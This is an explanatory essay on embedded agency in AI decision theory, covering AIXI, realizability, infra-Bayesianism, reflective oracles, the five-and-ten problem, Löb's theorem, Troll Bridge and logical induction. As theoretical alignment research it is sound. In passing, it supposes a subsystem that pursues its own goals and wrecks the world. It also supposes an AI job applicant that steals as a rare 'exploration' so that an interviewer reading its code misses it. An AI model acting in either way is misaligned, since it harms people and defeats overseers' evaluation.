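Hutter claims in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. He adds that it is more a definition than an algorithm, because a computer could at best produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice.

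The formula separates the agent from its environment. The actions are inputs to q, and nothing inside q produces them. In causal-graph terms, no arrow runs into an action, so AIXI treats its actions much like interventions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI's mixture of hypotheses "explicitly causal".

Each "max" also assumes that AIXI will still exist to choose an action. A program q can return zero reward forever after some action, but it cannot represent the destruction or reprogramming of the computer that chooses the actions. Finally, AIXI considers every computable environment but is not computable itself, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI or another agent like it.

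### What changes for Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which embedded agents differ from AIXI. Embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts like those around them. These differences are connected. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and then it is unclear which outputs are the agent's own. The differences lead Demski and Garrabrant to four areas of research: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

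In decision theory, choosing the best action normally means finding the input that gives a function its highest value, but Emmy has no such function. If two robots run her code and have had the same experiences, the results of "my cooperating" depend on whether she draws her own boundary around one robot or both. Anyone who writes down a decision problem has already drawn this boundary. The payoff table for Newcomb's problem describes a world with a gap where the agent goes, so we can put different agents into the gap and compare how they do. Demski and Garrabrant think that most of the work lies in making this gap. An agent inside the problem cannot observe how outcomes depend on it, and it may be able to prove which action it will take, which makes the other actions hard to evaluate.

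Embedded world-models have a size problem, because a complete model of Emmy's world would have to include Emmy and therefore the model itself. She needs coarser models, of things like tables and chairs, and a way to move between these and more detailed models that may contradict them. If a better model leaves out something she values, she has to work out what to want instead, a problem called an ontological crisis. Even if she knew the laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe, she could derive only some of the consequences and would have logical uncertainty about the rest.

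An embedded agent also has to find itself in its model. Demski and Garrabrant describe a proposal in which the agent keeps what it knows by introspection separate from its hypotheses about the universe, and connects the two with a "bridging hypothesis". They are unsure whether this is the right structure and note that it isn't how we imagine babies learning.

Robust delegation concerns successors, including the agent's own future self. Emmy may plan the route to a new city but not each step, because she trusts her later self to handle those. It is much harder to say when she should trust a successor cleverer than she is, especially if she cannot state exactly what she wants. Updateless decision theory makes this worse because it requires the earlier, less capable self to choose a rule covering every possible observation. With only two actions and ten possible observations, there are 1,024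 rules to compare. Subsystem alignment concerns conflict inside the agent. If Emmy wants to save the world and sets up a subsystem whose only aim is to make money, the subsystem may propose plans that make money but wreck the world. She could also create such a subsystem by accident, since searching a large enough space of possible solutions may turn up something that pursues its own goals.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

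A Bayesian agent gives each of a set of hypotheses a prior weight, then shifts weight towards those that predict well. Most guarantees about such agents assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses with positive weight. AIXI meets this condition in any computable environment. Emmy can't store even one exact hypothesis about her world, so she probably doesn't meet it.

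Some of the theory survives. Let π(h) be the prior weight of hypothesis h. The agent's probability for any series of observations is a weighted average over its hypotheses, so

P(observations) ≥ π(h) × P(observations according to h)

If a predictor's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, the agent's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most log₂(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the prior weight of h. For a prior weight of 1/1,000, this is about 10 bits over the agent's entire life. Under AIXI's prior, the bound is the length of the hypothesis's program in bits. The bound holds even if no hypothesis is true, so AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor in any world. Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that AIXI doesn't really assume a computable world.

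For example, suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, and gives each a weight of one half. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The agent is 98% sure of the first hypothesis whenever heads lead by ten, and 98% sure of the second whenever tails lead by ten. A fair coin will produce both situations again and again, so the agent's beliefs never settle. It never does more than 1 bit worse than the better of its two hypotheses, as the theorem guarantees. But its probabilities are not calibrated, because most of the time it gives heads a probability near 0.6 or 0.4 when the right figure is 0.5.

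Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, the agent's estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, its estimates of unobserved variables may be bad, and its attempts to identify causal structure may fail. In the lesion example, the last failure occurs if the agent has never thought of the lesion and every graph it considers has an arrow from smoking to cancer and no common cause of the two. The agent can fit the records of a thousand people perfectly and will predict well whether the next smoker has cancer. But it will believe that making someone smoke gives them a 0.275 probability of cancer, when the true figure is 0.14. The limit on its loss applies only to predictions of what it will observe, not to predictions of the effects of interventions.

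AIXI has the same weakness. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the known results about how well it acts all require realizability. One result is that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn from its prior, which is nearly true by definition. Another is that a version of AIXI with some randomness in its choices eventually does as well as possible in any environment that a computer with a source of random numbers could produce.

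Demski and Garrabrant accept that, in general, an idealisation such as AIXI doesn't have to run on a real machine. They object that AIXI succeeds by being much larger than its environment, so it is an idealised solution to a different problem from Emmy's.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Vanessa Kosoy and others developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with the lack of realizability. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, so the agent can specify the features of the world that it understands and leave the rest open.

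For the coin, one such hypothesis is that the probability of heads on each toss is between 0.4 and 0.6. This hypothesis includes the fair coin, although the agent never had to single it out. It also includes a coin whose bias changes within that range from toss to toss, in a pattern too complicated for the agent to describe.

An act's expected utility can differ across the distributions in the set, so the agent ranks acts or policies by their lowest expected utility, as did the buyer who declined both of the seller's boxes. This rule can make an agent very cautious. If a bet costs 45 cents and returns $1 on heads, and the lowest probability of heads in the set is 0.40, the lowest expected gain is 0.40 − 0.45 = −$0.05. The agent therefore refuses the bet, even though it would gain 5 cents on average if the coin were fair.

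The approach still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which the true environment must belong to one of the sets. Someone also has to choose sets narrow enough to be useful. Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) applies these ideas to naturalized induction, the problem of learning a model of the world that includes oneself. Wyeth and Hutter set it aside as a more extreme departure from AIXI than the ones they study.

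### Agents that model each other

Realizability may be unrealistic for a single agent, but it is at least consistent, whereas it may be contradictory when agents model each other. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction. If the builders will see the map and have decided to prove it wrong, no map can be accurate. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors when each player can predict the other's move and wants to win.

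Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomise. If both players choose each move with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing, and their predictions of each other are correct. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player would gain by changing only their own. But in this solution the players already know their opponent's strategy, whereas an agent like AIXI has to learn it.

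Two agents can learn each other's policies only if each starts by giving some positive probability to the other's true policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is difficult. Suppose each agent has a list of policies that the other might follow. The first agent works out its best policy, which may not be on the second agent's list. Adding it to that list changes the second agent's beliefs, and so may change its best policy. The new policy may not be on the first agent's list, and adding it there can change the first agent's best policy again. The agents need a pair of lists that already contain the best policies for agents who use those lists. Simulating the other agent doesn't help, because it would have to simulate the first agent in turn, and neither simulation would finish.

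Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a general solution in 2015, called a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Ordinary oracles form a hierarchy in which each can answer questions about the machines below it, but not about machines that use the oracle itself. A reflective oracle can do both, and it avoids contradiction by answering at random when a definite answer would make itself false.

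A program can ask the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. An oracle that always gives the same answer is wrong, because the program outputs 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no". If the oracle instead answers "yes" at random half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability one half. Neither output is then more likely, so neither answer is false. Players in rock-paper-scissors can consult such an oracle about each other, and its random answers lead them to an equilibrium. Agents are then programs with access to the oracle, like the rest of the environment, so a theory no longer has to treat them differently.

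Reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, can give positive probability to environments that contain other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent approach that other researchers may have undervalued. They point out that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, so a program could approximate such an agent's choices more closely the longer it ran. The original AIXI may be harder to compute, since no one has shown that it can be approximated in this way.

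Reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computing power and knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it explains little about how an agent could improve its own reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues also call the agents in the main results of this kind "decoupled", because they predict other agents but treat their own policy as outside the world.

### Sequences of actions

An agent that regards its own actions as part of the world can learn from them. The dispute between EDT and CDT therefore arises again, now over a sequence of choices. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies an agent whose environment has a hidden state s. The state can influence all the agent's actions and percepts, as the lesion influences both smoking and cancer. The agent has a probabilistic model, μ, of the hidden state, its percepts and its own future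 actions.

The value of taking action a after history h is

V(h, a) = sum over percepts e of P(e) × [utility(e) + value of following the policy from then on]

The theories differ in P(e), and the difference comes down to how much weight the agent gives each hidden state:

| Theory | Probability of the next percept | Weight on hidden state s |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | μ(e given h and a) | μ(s given h and a) |
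| Policy-evidential | μ(e given h, a and the policy's later actions) | μ(s given h, a and the policy's later actions) |
| Causal | μ(e given h and do(a)) | μ(s given h) |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) extends naturally to sequential decisions in two ways, with the agent treating either only its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Causal decision theory (CDT) has only one natural extension, because intervening on later actions as well as the next one does not change the probability of the next percept, as Everitt and colleagues prove. Each theory also requires a time-consistent policy, one that the agent would still choose at every later point.

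One of their examples resembles Skyrms's case, in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor and an even prior probability that the box is full, some of the policies have these values:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
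| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Choosing to look is not evidence about what the box contains, so the action-evidential value of looking and then taking one box is 500,000. The policy-evidential value is 990,000 because the plan to take one box later is evidence that the box is full. But neither evidential agent would carry out that plan after seeing the contents, so both choose not to look and take one box.

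Another example is meant to make the two evidential theories choose differently. An agent has an even chance of having a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. A doctor can remove the parasite for a fee of 4 units of utility, and an untreated parasite reduces the agent's utility by 10. A healthy agent will certainly meet a kitten, while an infected one will meet a kitten with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten is worth 1, but infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%, so an evidential agent who meets a kitten won't pet it. The action-evidential value of avoiding both doctor and kitten is about −4.3, so the action-evidential agent sees the doctor. The policy-evidential value is about −3.5, so the policy-evidential agent stays at home. Everitt and colleagues explain that the policy-evidential agent takes its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy.

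The numbers don't really support this explanation. In the model, an infected agent who meets no kitten must still take a second action, which has no effect, and each option has a probability of one half. Conditioning on the whole policy means conditioning on this action too, which makes infection look less likely. Without the second action, the policy-evidential value of staying at home would be about −5.1, and both agents would see the doctor. This example illustrates the distinction between the two theories poorly, although the values for looking in the box show that the distinction is real.

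The causal theory also depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. The modeller can always rewrite the model with a single hidden state and treat the remaining uncertainty as chance. The probabilities of actions and percepts stay the same, so the evidential values don't change. But the causal theory now agrees with the action-evidential one, and recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

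Everitt and colleagues' agents also start with an accurate model, act for a fixed number of steps, and must give every action some positive probability even though their policies are deterministic. The environment model doesn't contain the agent's own program or any logical connection between the choices of two copies of the agent, so the researchers don't consider these agents fully embedded.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

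The most direct way to embed AIXI is to let its hypotheses predict the whole interleaved sequence of actions and percepts, not just the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that made that action likely, so it follows a form of action-evidential decision theory.

Researchers had generally assumed that joint AIXI would fail, but had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail to learn about an extremely simple environment, in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's hypotheses give to the correct rewards shrinks towards zero. For the original AIXI, which takes the actions as given, that probability stays above a fixed positive number. Joint AIXI does worse because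 it also weights its hypotheses by how well they predict the actions, so a hypothesis that predicts the rewards correctly can still lose weight if it predicts the actions badly.

This result is limited because its proof lets an adversary choose the actions, in a sequence that no computer program could generate. Joint AIXI might never act that way, and nobody knows whether it behaves well when it chooses its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter also find a partial remedy. Some of joint AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the agent learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

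Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that scores each hypothesis only on its predictions of percepts. Up to a constant factor, it gives the actual percepts at least as much probability as the original AIXI's mixture does. They describe it as giving some weight to both CDT and EDT, but judging them by the standards of CDT.

### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues also have the agent predict its own actions, but they are mainly interested in what this does to its dealings with other agents. Their agent's hypotheses are about universes, where a universe includes both the agent's policy and everything around it. If w is the agent's weight on a universe after history h, its prediction for a percept e, supposing that it takes action a, is

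P(e given h and a) = sum over universes of w(universe given h and a) × P(e in that universe given h and a)

An embedded best response is a policy that does best according to beliefs of this kind, including the agent's beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with that of others.

The twins' game, with payoffs of 2 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting, shows how this works. Suppose the agent gives weight w/2 to a universe in which both players cooperate, w/2 to one in which both defect, and 1 − w to one in which each independently tosses a coin. If the agent supposes that it will cooperate, the universe in which both defect drops out, and the weight on mutual cooperation rises to w. The expected payoffs are

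cooperate: w × 2 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 + w

defect: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 2 = 2 − w

so it cooperates if w is above one half. This corresponds to the earlier threshold of a 75% chance that the other player does the same. Unlike a follower of functional decision theory, the embedded agent needs only a statistical expectation that similar agents behave similarly, which it can learn.

An agent can predict its own actions without using the evidential rule. A causal agent could start with the same three hypotheses and keep their weights fixed whatever it was about to do. It would expect the other player to cooperate half the time whatever it did, so defecting would be worth 2 and cooperating 1. But this calculation requires an assumption about what the other player would do if the agent defected in the universe where both cooperate. The agent's probabilities don't include this information, because its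 defecting has probability zero in that universe. A causal graph could supply it. The evidential rule needs only the joint distribution, which makes it the natural rule for an agent that only predicts sequences.

Meulemans and colleagues also argue for the evidential rule on the grounds that similarities between agents are real. Agents may share an origin, like several AI systems built from one base model, or they may have arrived at similar solutions to the same task. An agent that ignored these similarities would discard evidence. A committed two-boxer will accept that this evidence matters for predicting what other agents do, but not that it should guide choice. The kitten case is awkward for the evidential side because the correlation there is also real, and it leads the evidential agent to give up a harmless pleasure.

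The main result is that agents that give positive probability to the true universe come to play something close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the universe and about its similarity to the other agents. Under additional conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium, in which their beliefs about similarity are true. Both definitions draw on Spohn's work on equilibria between players whose choices depend on each other. Both allow cooperation in the twins' game, where the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

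However, cooperation is not guaranteed. Bayesian learning makes an agent's predictions accurate for the histories that actually occur, but an agent that always defects never finds out what would have happened if it had cooperated, so its initial beliefs matter a great deal. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours cooperation, because a universe that contains the same program twice has a shorter description than one that contains two unrelated programs of that length. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This may not be enough information for cooperation in the twins' game, which requires w to exceed one half.

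To satisfy the condition that the true universe has positive probability, Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that it exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. Like AIXI, it is an ideal with unlimited computing power, and its hypotheses include every computable universe. The agent is therefore part of the universe it models but, unlike Emmy, is not too small to model it.

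## Reasoning about an action the agent can prove it will not take

An agent that models its own program may be able to work out what it will do before acting. Levi thought that an agent certain of its own act has nothing left to decide, but a program that can read its own code may be unable to avoid such certainty. To compare its options, it then has to suppose that it does something it has proved it won't do. Functional decision theory relies on suppositions of this kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares left open how to define them. The difficulty arises even in a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

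### Two programs and two bills

Demski and Garrabrant write this choice, the five-and-ten problem, as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe, U, returns the money that the agent gets:

- If A() = 10, return 10.
- If A() = 5, return 5.

The agent, A, chooses a bill:

- Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
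- If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
- Otherwise, return 10.

The rule looks harmless, because the agent takes the smaller bill only if it has proved that the smaller bill pays more.

An agent could instead compare conditional expected utilities, as EDT recommends. But if it is already certain that it will take the $5, then

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(takes $10 and gets $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

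which has no value. The agent can't evaluate the $10 at all. The proof-searching agent never divides by zero, but it can evaluate the $10 wrongly. *5 and 10*, an entry on LessWrong, gives an informal version of the mistake. An agent knows that it always takes the larger sum. It infers that if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be the larger sum, and so it takes the $5.

### How Löb's theorem leads to the $5

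Let □X mean that X is provable in the formal theory the agent uses, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. One might expect such a theory to vouch for its own proofs, by proving "if X is provable, then X" for every sentence X. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can do this only for sentences it can already prove. In symbols,

□(□X → X) → □X

In words, if the theory proves that a proof of X would make X true, then the theory proves X.

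The argument for the theorem resembles the liar paradox. Take a sentence C that is equivalent to "if C is provable, then X". Suppose C is provable. Proofs can be checked within the theory, so the theory can also prove that C is provable, and from these two facts it can prove X. By assumption, the theory proves that if X is provable, then X is true, so X is true. The theory has therefore proved that if C is provable, then X. This is equivalent to C, so the theory has also proved C. It can then prove that C is provable, and X follows.

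To apply this to the two bills, let B be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The theory can reason as follows:

1. Suppose B is provable.
2. The agent searches long enough to find a proof of B. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of B is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10. In formal logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so the second half of B is true too.
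5. Therefore, if B is provable, B is true.

By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves line 5 also proves B. So a proof of B exists, the agent finds it, and the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, which is true only because it takes the $5. It can also prove that taking the $10 would bring it $10, and the two results don't contradict each other because it doesn't take the $10. But under its rule, only proofs that favour the $5 affect its choice.

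The argument depends on several features of the set-up:

- The theory can describe both programs and its own proofs.
- The agent searches for long enough. Strictly, "provable" here has to mean "provable within the agent's time limit", which calls for a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Andrew Critch published one in 2016.
- The rule treats the bills differently, since the $5 needs a proof and the $10 is the default. If we swapped them, the same argument would lead the agent to the $10.
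- "If" has its meaning from formal logic, so anything at all follows from a false supposition.

Giving the agent more time to search for proofs doesn't help. A short search might miss the spurious proof, in which case the agent takes its default action, but a long search finds it.

### Attempts to repair the agent

The agent could search for a proof of what taking each bill would pay, starting with the shortest proofs, and take the bill with the higher payoff in the first proof it finds. In the original problem it would take the $10, because both payoffs can be derived from the universe's code in a few steps. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer as the universe becomes more complicated. If U were replaced with a program that computes the same outputs in a convoluted way, the shortest proof would be spurious, because it wouldn't have to work through the added complications.

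A second idea is the chicken rule, which makes an agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Vladimir Nesov calls this playing chicken with the universe, in the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), the forum version of part of *Embedded Agency*. The rule blocks the argument above at step 2. A proof of B, combined with the easy proof that the $10 pays $10, would show that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the rule would then make the agent take it. If the theory is consistent, the agent can never prove in advance which bill it will leave.

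In the same discussion, Garrabrant points out that the rule was designed for agents that know every consequence of what they have proved. An agent with a limited search might find a proof of "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without finding a proof of "I take the $5". The rule wouldn't apply then, and the agent could use the longer sentence to complete the circular argument.

An agent that knows its own code can still doubt that its circuits will work. This doubt makes probabilities conditional on its unlikely actions defined, but it doesn't make them sensible. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent nearly always takes the left path. It would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do many other harmful things. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10 to a healthy agent, and damage subtracts 100. Given that the agent goes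 right, it is damaged, so going right has an expected utility of −90. The agent therefore goes left unless it is damaged, which keeps its estimate accurate.

Doubt does not prevent spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same argument on the assumption that it does. One commenter proposed a subtler kind of doubt, in which the agent gives each action an infinitely small probability and ignores any proof about what it will do itself. Garrabrant answered with two identical agents who each choose between the two bills and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Let p be one agent's probability of taking the $10. It can prove that its twin will do whatever it does, which makes its expected payoff 5 + 5p. By Löb's theorem it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, which makes its expected payoff 5 − 5p. If it takes the $5 whenever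 its proofs conflict like this, the second proof is correct. The agent ignores proofs about itself but gets the same information from proofs about its twin. The commenter replied that if both twins really contain a random element, neither can prove that they will match.

Adding real randomness changes the agent's behaviour as well as its beliefs. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and learns from what happens. It must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One drawback is that some random actions are irreversible. An agent that explores on 1% of occasions might shut itself off on one of them.

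A deeper problem is that exploration tests a single act rather than the agent's policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone too honest to steal. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing, so the agent profits from stealing. If stealing were the agent's normal policy, nobody would hire it. In causal terms, a random choice is like a randomised trial on the act, so it reveals the effect of do(act), but the agent needs to know the effect of do(rule). Garrabrant similarly observes that a source of true randomness, with a promise that the random bits affect nothing else, would in effect let an agent carry out CDT.

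The agent could instead perform the surgery on its program. In its model, it would replace itself with a program that always returns 10, then with one that always returns 5, and compare the results. This gives the right answer for the two bills. But another agent that reads source code may treat the replacement program differently from the original. And in the twin dilemma, replacing one twin's program leaves the other's unchanged, so the agent defects.

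### Two ways to reason from an impossible supposition

Philosophers call conditionals with an impossible antecedent, including logical counterfactuals, counterpossibles. Some are easy to understand. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for a large class of hard problems, but they can still reason sensibly about what would happen to internet security if one did. Their reasoning would remain sensible even if someone proved that no such method exists. Yet formal logic treats all counterpossibles as equally true. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein try to build a decision theory that can tell good counterpossibles from bad ones.

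Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt uses logical graphs like the one for the twin dilemma. This requires recognising the agent's algorithm wherever it runs, which is difficult, and working out how a change to its output would affect other algorithms. If the agent's algorithm returned something else, an algorithm defined as "do what the agent does 80% of the time" would clearly change with it. The effect is less clear for algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, or that depend on a rough model of it. Structural equations specify these effects for ordinary variables, but Soares and Fallenstein know of no corresponding rule for how changing one mathematical fact would change another.

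The second attempt does not use the graph. The environment is a program, E, that contains the agent and returns an outcome. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through its list of actions and checks whether Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = this action, then E() = this outcome". It takes the first action for which there is a proof. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes the first action on its list.

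In the twin dilemma, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. No proof shows that cooperating yields 3, because the twin would cooperate too, and none shows that defecting yields 3. The agent moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. It doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because any proof about E covers every place where the algorithm runs.

This procedure defines a best action and is not meant to run, since no program can decide in general whether a proof exists. It also needs the outcome to be provable, so it can't deal with chance, or with other agents that are searching for proofs about what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein are most troubled by a simpler failure. Suppose the procedure is used to evaluate a program that always returns Low, where High would yield 3, Med 2 and Low 1. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if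 A() = Med, then E() = 3". If the procedure considers Med before High, it selects Med as the best action.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that this doesn't happen when the program being evaluated is the procedure itself. If arithmetic proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent looks for the best outcome first, so it would take either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So the agent either gets the best outcome or finds only genuine proofs. In particular, it takes the $10.

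This solves the five-and-ten problem for an ideal agent. It works because of the order in which the agent searches and because the agent is examining itself, but it gives no general account of what would follow if a program returned something else. Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't clear that a satisfactory account exists.

### Troll Bridge

A problem found by Sam Eisenstat suggests that using probabilities doesn't avoid this difficulty, even though an agent that weighs risks doesn't need a proof before it acts. Demski later explained the problem with a story about a troll. An agent wants to cross a bridge, which is worth +10, while staying on its own side is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason.

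The agent's beliefs respect logic, in that it gives probability 1 to whatever its theory proves and 0 to whatever its theory refutes. It follows a probabilistic version of the chicken rule:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(don't cross) = 0, don't cross.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and don't cross if they are equal.

The troll counts the first clause as the dumb reason. If the agent's logic is consistent, it will never cross for that reason, and a crossing based on expected utility would be perfectly safe. But let T be the sentence "if I cross, my utility is −10". The agent can reason as follows:

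1. Suppose T is provable.
2. Suppose also that I cross. Either crossing had the higher expected utility or P(cross) was 0.
3. Since T is provable, crossing can't have had the higher expected utility, because I would have been certain that it led to −10.
4. So P(cross) was 0, I crossed for the dumb reason, and the troll blew up the bridge. My utility is −10.
5. Therefore, if T is provable, T is true.

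By Löb's theorem, T is provable, so the agent is certain that crossing would destroy the bridge and does not cross. It would refuse no matter how small the loss from the explosion was, even a millionth of a unit, although it would gain 10 by crossing safely.

In another version of the problem, the agent acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. This agent can't prove that its own logic is consistent, which partly justifies its refusal to cross. That justification isn't available to an agent that weighs risks, because it could assign inconsistency a small probability and cross anyway.

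Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion. Inconsistency in the agent's logic corresponds to the lesion, and crossing corresponds to smoking, which is only a symptom of the lesion. Some commenters defend the agent's reasoning, since anyone who saw this agent cross could correctly infer that something had gone wrong with it. Demski replies that an agent shouldn't use this inference to decide what to do. Suppose a chess player sees that sacrificing her queen would force checkmate in four moves. It would be odd for her to keep the queen on the grounds that only bad players give up their queens and a bad player would bungle the next three moves. She has to work out what the move leads to before she can call it bad.

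Random exploration doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can count exploring as another dumb reason, and a similar proof still works. Demski adds that an agent that learns its mathematical beliefs over time could cross safely for years, then find the proof and never cross again. One critic doubts that the proof works for agents that don't know all the consequences of their beliefs. Demski answers that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds, and that this one is short. Loosening the connection between an agent's probabilities and its proofs can block the argument, but then an agent that reasoned more carefully would do worse.

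The problem is contrived, and the troll is designed to punish use of the chicken rule. Still, the rule was meant to prevent spurious proofs, and in this problem a spurious proof depends on the rule.

Probabilistic beliefs help more with another difficulty that Löb's theorem creates, that of an agent trusting its successors. An agent that must prove its successor's actions are good would like to rely on the successor's proofs, but it can't show in general that whatever a theory like its own proves is true. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents who reason probabilistically don't face this obstacle. They also sketch conditions under which expected-utility maximisers who follow versions of updateless decision theory would preserve their own properties over time. These results don't supply a theory of what would follow from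 an action the agent doesn't take.

### Logical induction

The agents described so far either know all the consequences of their beliefs or have no graded beliefs about what they haven't proved. A realistic agent doesn't know all the consequences, but has degrees of belief about those it hasn't proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presents a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines them as it computes. These statements include unproved conjectures and claims about the outputs of long computations or the algorithm's own probabilities.

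The algorithm is based on a market in which traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a statement turns out to be true. The price of a share is the statement's probability. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the algorithm kept giving a probability of 0.7 to distant binary digits of π being 1, and only half of them were. A trader could sell those shares at 70 cents and profit without limit, so the prices must move towards 0.5, even for digits that the algorithm has no time to compute.

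This is a strong standard for beliefs. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory sets no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will take.

A logical inductor can keep a wrong estimate of an action the agent never takes. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that repeatedly chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, using a logical inductor to estimate how much it would get from each. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth in the inductor's market. It bets that if the agent takes the $5 it will get $5, and that if the agent takes the $10 it will get nothing. Its wealth moves the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 is correct, and the market calls off the bet about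 the $10 because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in every later round, so the wrong price is never corrected.

A comment on the post notes that the inductor would get this example right if it gave probability 1 to everything it had already proved, since the payoffs are easy to prove. But an agent needs an inductor mainly for problems where it can't prove the payoffs. Assuming that one trader holds most of the wealth is also extreme. Another comment defends such worst cases because logical inductors are otherwise hard to analyse.

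With exploration, the agent learns to take the $10 nearly always. Garrabrant then adds a large reward for being predicted to take the $5, for example $100 times the predicted probability, where the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. An agent that nearly always took the $5 would receive about $105 a round. In the rare rounds when it explored by taking the $10, it would receive about $110, because the predictor can't foresee exploration. So the agent learns to prefer the $10, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent ends up with about $10 a round. This is a numerical version of the security guard's problem, and it resembles what Bell and colleagues found for trial-and-error learners when the predictor foresees only their policy.

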